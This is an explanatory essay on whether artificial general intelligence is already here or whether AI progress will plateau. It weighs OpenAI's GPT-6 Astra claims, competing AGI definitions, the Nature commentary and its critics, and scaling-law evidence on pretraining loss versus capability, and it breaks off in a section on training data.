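# Is AGI a mirage? The case that AI progress will plateau and the case that AGI is already here

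## What AGI means and three ways it could be a mirage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad and as strong as a human's. Authors word the definition differently, and much of the argument about AGI depends on those differences. Several large AI companies, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, say their goal is to build such a system.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Android Authority noted that the company made no official declaration. Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but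 he now thought it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He put particular weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would.

Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a major business partner of OpenAI, wrote that AGI "has arrived". Specialists disputed this, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported two of the first objections. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said nobody could judge the claim because AGI had no stable definition. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, similarly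 observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

The two Australian objections are hard to reconcile, because Walsh assumes that we could tell an AGI from a system that falls just short, an assumption Johnson doubts.

### What kind of system Astra is

Astra is a large language model, which is a mathematical function with many billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training the model means adjusting these numbers.

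In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text and other data, predicting at each point what comes next. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Predicting the next word well takes grammar, a great many facts and some ability to follow an argument. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They have also fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. These formulas are a large part of why companies keep building bigger models. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra's training run was the company's largest "by far", and the first time it had pretrained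 on more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do this work) at its site in Texas.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user wants. Later training stages address this, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, in which Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, because nobody could write down all the rules. The method is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily, such as code that must pass a set of tests or a formal proof. For an essay or a business plan, the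 score has to come from people or another model. This is probably one reason AI ability is jagged, meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy.

Developers put the trained model to work by running it in a loop, with tools, towards a goal. They call the result an agent and the software around the model its harness. One of OpenAI's demonstration tasks for Astra was to fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement. In outline, the harness for a task like this gives the model its instructions and the current state of the screen. The model outputs an action, such as a click or a typed figure. The harness carries it out and returns the new state of the screen, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or a person steps in.

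The choice of harness, the software around a model, can greatly change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and at 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The AGI Society presents the two figures together. A claim that a model has or lacks some ability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness. The foundation called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

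### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper on military risk that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take the place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Such systems would not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. This is a demanding definition and a practical one, based on what a system can do rather than how it works.

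AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. The philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and "weak AI" seemed an unkind label for a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. Somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper to the group a few years later.

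For a long time, only a small and unfashionable circle used the term AGI. In the 1990s, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Legg brought the ambition into business when he founded DeepMind, now part of Google, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Even Hassabis hesitated before saying "AGI" on a San Francisco stage in August 2010, according to a profile on the site of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. By contrast, OpenAI put AGI at the head of its founding principles, in a charter that Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018.

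The term AGI also appeared in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still don't call Astra AGI, Microsoft would once have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, but the two companies replaced that trigger with fixed dates in April 2026. Brockman then told reporters at the Astra briefing that AGI was no longer related to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept of mission or spirit. If that is right, declaring AGI would once have had large commercial consequences but no longer had any by September.

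### Five definitions

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not kept to it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission in April without defining AGI. Reporters also paraphrase the definition loosely. Forlini, covering the Astra launch, gave the charter's definition as *all* economically valuable work, a far higher bar than *most*.

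*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with skilled adults. The tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or judging one's own confidence. Todd summarises the levels in *Do we already have AGI?*: a system that matches the 50th percentile of skilled people is "competent" AGI, one at the 90th percentile is "expert", and one that beats everybody is superintelligent. *Levels of AGI* puts autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool to a fully independent agent.

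François Chollet, who designed the original ARC benchmark, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He therefore rejects lists of accomplishments as a measure of intelligence. Skill alone proves little, in his view, because a developer can increase it by adding training data.

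*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others, defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure is based on the psychology of human ability and covers ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision, hearing and speed. An AI system gets a score for each ability and a total score.

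Legg now also uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do everything that human minds, including exceptional ones, have achieved.

| Definition | Breadth | Level: whose performance is the bar | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, without saying which | Required ("highly autonomous") |
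| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" rung | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult | On a separate scale |
| Chollet | Tasks new to the system | Human efficiency at learning | Not part of the definition |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Not part of the definition |
| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | The usual range of human cognition | A typical person | An agent, with no stated degree of independence |

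Breadth and level of ability are easy to confuse. Musser separates them with two examples: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The comparison group matters just as much. Todd argues for comparing AI with skilled people, because nobody fills a job by hiring a person at random. Johnson objects to how the charter defines breadth. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the bar could rise or fall without any change in the machines.

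The same system can therefore meet one definition of AGI and fail another without anyone having made a mistake. Imagine an AI that does most paid work, unaided, better than the people now doing it, but still fails at a few things any child can do. It meets the definition in OpenAI's charter but not the one for Minimal AGI, and Walsh's eight-year-old is a serious objection only to a claim of Minimal AGI. Now imagine an AI that has the skills of a median professional across office work but needs a person to check every step. It could count as "competent" under *Levels of AGI*, but hardly as "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires. Chollet could deny that either system is intelligent in the relevant sense if it had needed vastly more practice than a human learner. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, has a similar complaint about current models. He told Musser that a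 truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet.

### Three claims in one word

Calling AGI a mirage means that it only appears to lie ahead. People who say this may be making any of three claims, none of which supports the others.

One way AGI could be a mirage is that progress plateaus, with a marked and lasting slowdown in capability gains before any system reaches human breadth and level. People who expect this consider AGI an intelligible goal but think the current approach will not reach it. Some expect the returns to more data and computing power to run out, while others think current methods lack an ingredient that general intelligence needs. Bach's complaint leans toward the second view. So does Goertzel's verdict after using Astra, that it only does faster what he could do himself and still lacks a creative spark, though neither remark is a prediction that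 progress will stop.

Another complaint, a natural one for people who think AGI is already here, is that the definition changes whenever machines come close to meeting it. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary to keep humans and machines apart when programs beat people at chess and Go, and again when chatbots arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The definition can also become easier to meet. Musser adds that the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase the distinction between human and machine, and a company with a model to sell has an obvious interest in an easy definition. The remedy for both kinds of change is to hold systems to wording fixed in advance.

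The remaining claim is that AGI is a label with no threshold behind it, so there was never a definite thing to reach. Johnson's objection is of this kind, and Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Goertzel, who helped spread the term, partly agrees. He told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and his history of the name concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. Todd grants that generality and skill both come in degrees and that any line across them is arbitrary. He still draws one at the human level, because a system able to do almost everything a person can would behave less like a tool and more like an addition to the workforce. An arbitrary line may still mark a point where the consequences change, and the main disagreement with those who would drop the term is over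 whether this one does.

Todd thinks AGI is not a mirage in any of these senses. Writing before Astra's release, he held that AGI is a meaningful target, that no system had yet reached it, and that AI would get much better again. Evidence against one of the opposing views may not count against the others. For example, measurements of steady or accelerating progress would count against a plateau but would not make the term AGI any more precise.

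## The case that AGI is already here

The most carefully argued case that AGI already exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In a commentary titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that the large language models of the time already had such intelligence.

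Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition, that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If "a human" means the best experts in every field combined, no living person meets the standard, a problem that Duraisamy, a sympathetic reader, points out in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. To avoid this problem, Chen and his co-authors set a lower standard, which requires breadth (ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not.

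### The argument from behaviour

The argument has four steps:

1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of how others behave, talk and solve problems.
2. They do not demand perfection, mastery of every subject or one particular way of thinking.
3. Frontier models now behave in the same ways, often to a higher standard than most people.
4. Without a good reason for a double standard, general intelligence is the best explanation in both cases.

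The four point out, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding, so they see no reason to insist on it for a machine. Dropping the demand for perfection also removes several standards that people tend to apply only to AI. A physicist can be good without matching Einstein. A mind also doesn't have to work like ours. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and humans are no less intelligent because they can't. Chen thinks many critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and so fail AI on tests that every individual human would fail too.

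The commentary grades the evidence for the claim about how models behave in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. The lowest, the "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers in San Diego ran a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and say who is human. The judges identified the model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

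In February the four claimed only the two lower tiers for frontier models. That is enough for their argument, because although most people could never win an olympiad medal, nobody doubts their general intelligence. Later achievements, such as Astra's improved result on gaps between prime numbers, which Fried mentions, can only help their case.

The weakest step is the claim that models supply the same kind of evidence as people. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also answer related questions that were not on it, and has many everyday skills besides. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that it is unsafe to infer such wider ability from a model's test results, because developers often train models narrowly for the types of question on the test. Their admission carries more weight because they agree with Chen and his co-authors that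 AGI has arrived. The same exam result therefore supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person. Testing a model in many fields helps, but a model with uneven abilities may still fail badly at something nobody thought to test.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus press this point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature. They recall Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly. More directly, they cite a 2025 study of medical models that became unstable after minor changes to the test, but stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, probably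 because they had found a shortcut.

Critics argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the definition. Each side accuses the other of changing what counts as AGI.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous post, has a more fundamental objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A look-up table with a suitable response to every possible input could in principle pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Behaviour is evidence, he says, but we have to weigh it alongside everything else we know. We can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. We know that teams of engineers built language models, so he thinks their human-like output should persuade us less.

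The look-up table shows that behaviour cannot define intelligence, but it is a poor explanation of how real models work. As Maudlin allows, such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. He replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good outputs at a manageable size, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The fake fruit is a better argument, and it does weaken the inference. It matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model has the same thing inside it that people have. A practical definition of AGI counts only what a system can get done, so a perfect fake would meet it as well as the real thing would.

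### Five objections and how well the replies work

Chen and his co-authors go through ten objections. The most familiar is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. The expert-tier evidence counts against that prediction, since olympiads set new problems every year. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that even when models proved open conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, they mainly searched and recombined existing techniques at speed. That may be true, but human mathematicians also do a lot of this, and a system that proves new theorems by recombining techniques is not failing on new problems.

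The reply is less convincing about understanding. The four say a system needs only to predict what would happen in different circumstances to have a model of the world. Ali Hasan, another commenter at Daily Nous, notes that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. The commentary does not address Searle's argument.

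Another objection is that language models have no body. The four reply that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. This answers anyone who thinks intelligence requires limbs, but it doesn't address a subtler worry from the commenter Will Conner, who suggests that a general intelligence may need to act, get feedback from its surroundings and adapt, all of which Hawking did. Duraisamy gives the best answer to Conner, pointing out that models now come with software that lets them write code, run it, see what went wrong and try again. This gives them feedback, but only from the parts of the world that a computer can reach.

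The objection about agency is harder to dismiss. Chen and his co-authors accept that models do not set their own goals, and that even a coding agent usually starts work only when a user gives it a task. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent in some sense, but it may not be able to do almost everything a human mind can do. Noticing that something needs doing, choosing a goal and dropping it when the situation changes are all cognitive tasks that people do every day. Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, finds a similar problem in the reply about bodies. He objects that Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what humans can do, then call it bias when a critic names something humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, likewise objects that they slip from "general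 intelligence" to "AGI". The oracle comparison supports the claim that models have general intelligence, but it does not show that they meet any definition of AGI that includes autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter.

Critics also object that a child learns a concept from a few examples while a model needs vast amounts of data. Proponents reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The comparison holds for finished skills, since both masters have already learned the game, but much human work consists of learning. A new employee, for example, has to pick up the habits of an office that no training data describes. Slow learning in such a case reduces a system's performance as well as its efficiency.

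Finally, models hallucinate, meaning they confidently state false things. The four reply that hallucination is becoming less common and that people also confidently assert false memories and biases. The human example shows that a general intelligence can make mistakes. But one commenter observes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a related experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models tended to give confident ratings even if the input explicitly warned of uncertainty. *Levels of AGI* says that an AGI should be able to judge how far to trust its own answers. The experiment dates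 from 2025 at the latest, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

### General from the start

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached the same conclusion in 2023, about much weaker models, by treating generality and level of ability as separate. They argued that the mistakes chatbots made that year, such as inventing court cases and getting simple sums wrong, showed that the models were not very good yet, but not that they were narrow.

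They describe five ways in which the models were general. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, and they did many kinds of task, from translation to customer support. They worked in dozens of languages, and some handled images, sound or video as well as text. Users could also teach a model a new task in the prompt, without further training, which the two consider especially important. In one example, they define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask the model for some, without showing it any. Earlier AI systems, even those that learned several tasks, could do only the tasks their engineers had foreseen. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed only bacterial infections.

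Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says that linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly in language models.

The 2023 essay compares these models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but we now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and its successors were faster and had more memory without being any more general. The comparison makes the models seem more general than they were. A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, but a chatbot in 2023 came with no such guarantee and could not have completed a month of accounting however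 long it was given. Kenny Easwaran writes at Daily Nous that Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but that it is not at all clear he would have applied it to intelligence.

The essay also limits its central claim, which is that the models can perform competently at pretty much any information task that humans can do, provided that someone can pose the task in natural language and measure the result. Much professional work fails the last condition, since nobody can easily score, for example, how well a manager handled a difficult year.

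Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest four reasons why people resist their conclusion: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the doubts about the tests bear directly on whether the conclusion is true, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig share some of them. They have a good answer to critics who insist that a real AGI must be built in a certain way, for instance with explicit symbols and rules. They say that if a well-made test is not enough to show intelligence, the critic should improve the test.

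Their argument establishes that the models of 2023 were much broader than any earlier AI system. Most definitions of AGI also require a certain level of ability, and those models were far below it.

### Agents that figure things out

In *2026*, published in January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", a definition meant for people who just want to get something done. The firm says this ability has three ingredients. The first is knowledge, which models gained from pretraining and which made ChatGPT a success in 2022. The second is time to reason before answering, which came with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. The third is the ability to keep trying until something works, which came with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code only in the few weeks before publication.

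The essay illustrates this with a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to represent the firm to software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, but job titles don't show who is good at the work, so it turns to recordings of conference talks. It finds more than fifty speakers and checks which of them have a real following on Twitter. Then it looks for people who have been posting less lately, which may mean they are losing interest in their job. Of the three who are left, one has just changed jobs and another has just raised money for her own company. The agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after it began.

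The agent changed its approach without being told to, which no chess program could do. But the story is incomplete as evidence of AGI, because the essay leaves out whether the candidate replied and whether she was any good. The link between fewer posts and an unhappy employee is also a guess. Sequoia Capital concedes that agents lose track of context and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. It estimated that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes, but few jobs consist of separate half-hour tasks.

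The authors acknowledge that they are investors and lack the authority to propose a technical definition. They are also urging founders to build and sell agents, so they have money at stake in their conclusion. That is a reason to check their claim by counting how often agents finish real work without help.

Duraisamy, who had long called AGI a distraction, accepts the functional claim, but only for AGI that is "jagged" and "operational", meaning defined by what the system does. He thinks AGI that isn't jagged is near but not here. Todd describes the same uneven abilities but concludes that we do not have AGI, so the two disagree far more about what counts as AGI than about what current systems can do.

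### Brockman and Huang

The declarations of September 2026 were much looser than any of these arguments. Brockman said "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler takes as a sign that the term is now just marketing (*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Altman had been less enthusiastic. According to Information Age, he said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

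Huang's statement was his second of the year. In March he cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On 26 August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks. Eleven days later he announced that it had arrived. "AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, because the word "general" is meant to exclude systems that can do only certain tasks.

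Both men have a lot to gain. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Huang noted that 400,000 more would soon come online. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Brockman knows Astra better than almost any outsider, so his opinion has some value. But he didn't tie it to any test, so nobody can check it now or clearly disprove it later.

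### Where the claim meets a definition

Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that people do many useful kinds of cognitive work that Opus 4.5 could not do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. One failure doesn't show that a model falls short of a definition based on "most" economically valuable work, but her example represents a large class of work. She thought agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they struggled with long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks. If most jobs depend on such projects, Opus 4.5 did not meet the charter's definition. Cotra also did not think that better prompts or a better harness would be enough to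 close the gap.

Cotra would rather drop the term AGI and watch for something more concrete, a self-sufficient population of AIs. If every human died, these systems could keep the power on, make new chips and copy themselves indefinitely. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy. They may mean that nothing much stranger is coming.

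Todd has the same suspicion, and asks why the world isn't crazier if AGI has arrived. He checked the systems of early 2026 against four prominent definitions: the "competent" rung of *Levels of AGI*, the ten abilities of *A Definition of AGI*, OpenAI's charter, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's, which requires an AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He found that the systems met none of them. They were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, could not remember what they had learned for much more than a week, and played Pokémon worse than children do. Some people answer that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. Todd replies that some of the gaps are in raw skill, and that we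 don't have AGI until someone has built that software.

Todd reads the charter strictly, taking it to mean that employers would prefer the AI for almost any job, whereas the charter says "most" work. His list is also partly out of date, because Brockman singled out operating a computer as Astra's strength. The list can't settle the question for Astra, but Todd's method of choosing a definition, finding an ordinary task that falls under it, and checking whether the system can do the task still works.

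The two AGI pioneers who spoke to Musser after the launch took less clear positions. Bach said a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than us, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. No human could meet that standard, so Chen and his co-authors would call it a demand for superintelligence. Goertzel's remark that Astra only does faster what he could do himself is a strange reason to deny that it has reached the human level. A system that could do everything an AI researcher can, only faster, would satisfy most definitions of AGI. An ability that Goertzel has and Astra lacks would count against it. He suggests a creative spark, which is very hard to test for.

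## The case that returns to scale will run out

Someone who expects AI progress to plateau can accept most of the evidence that AGI is already here, including the olympiad medals and the coding agents. This version of the plateau argument is about cost. Companies have improved their models largely by putting more computing power, data and money into them, and each gain costs far more than the last. If the next gain becomes unaffordable before AI matches the breadth and level of human ability, AGI will not arrive for a long time, even if it is possible in principle.

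### The scaling law

The argument starts from the scaling law that relates computing power to pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token (a word or a piece of one) is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the test text. It would be about 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if that probability were always one.

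In its simplest form the scaling law is:

L(C) = E + a · C^(−α)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C arithmetic operations.
- E is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training could tell a model whether a stranger will say "chocolate" or "tea".
- a · C^(−α) is the reducible loss, the part that more computing power can remove. The constant a sets its overall size.
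- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as C grows.

Researchers estimate E, a and α by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to their losses.

If α is 0.05, halving the reducible loss means multiplying the computing power C by a factor k such that k^(−0.05) = 1/2. So k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes only 11% of the remaining reducible loss. The factor k depends heavily on α. If α were 0.1, halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the computing power.

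A million is also roughly the factor by which OpenAI scaled up pretraining between GPT-1 and GPT-4, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. With α at 0.05, that increase would have halved the reducible loss once. Optimists can point to how much the models improved over that one halving, since GPT-1 could barely hold a paragraph together, but a second halving would take a million times the computing power of GPT-4. The forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, uses a historical growth rate for computing power of three to four times a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten to thirteen years, and according to the same forecast, continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

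The calculation assumes that training methods stay the same, but they have improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. If that trend and the growth in physical computing power both continued, effective computing power would grow 18- to 24-fold a year and increase by a factor of a million in less than five years. The sixfold figure is an average of past benchmark results, so it's a shaky basis for a forecast. But anyone who concludes from the scaling law that progress must stop has to assume that software will stop improving too.

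### Loss and ability

The other problem with inferring a plateau from the formula is that it predicts loss, while users care about what a model can do. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. For example, a proof 1,000 tokens long might depend on one difficult step. If a better model raises the probability of the right token at that step from 1% to 90%, it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, yet the average loss over the proof falls by only 0.0045. According to the software company Weights & Biases, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team made a similar point, that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

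Ability can also improve while the loss hardly moves. AI companies usually keep their pretraining loss secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed how OpenAI's had changed since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied, stressing that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

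| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. OpenAI got most of that gain from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 with the older approach, pretraining it with about ten times more computing power than GPT-4. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points but scored well below o3, even though its loss (its error in predicting text) was clearly lower than o3's. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic had the same loss to three decimal places but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

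Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its abilities but doesn't cap them. So even if lowering the loss is getting very expensive, it doesn't follow that improving AI is too. OpenAI hardly needed lower loss for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages. Models even shrank for a while. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that GPT-4o and its contemporaries were between a quarter and an eighth of GPT-4's size, with comparable or better performance.

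The comparison is weaker as a reason for confidence about the future. Companies found a second source of gains when the first became expensive, but they may not find a third.

### The AI100 panel's warning

The most prominent recent case for limits comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the third report, published on 10 November 2026. The twelve panellists, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but they think new, high-quality data is now running short and computing power for frontier models costs too much.

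The report is an expert assessment of the field, and the panel did not have the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released over the next month. Its economic evidence is more concrete. The panellists find no sign of AI's impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

They also don't predict a plateau. They expect developers to turn to better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning for further gains. That may be why the panel could include both Peter Norvig, who thinks AGI arrived by 2023, and Toby Walsh, who disputed OpenAI's claim to have reached it in September. The report also included a warning that it would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

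### Data

Under a common rule of thumb, developers should increase a model's size and the amount of training text in equal proportion, so a million times the computing power calls for about a thousand times the text. The supply of good human writing is almost certainly nowhere near a thousand times what the developers of GPT-4 had already used.

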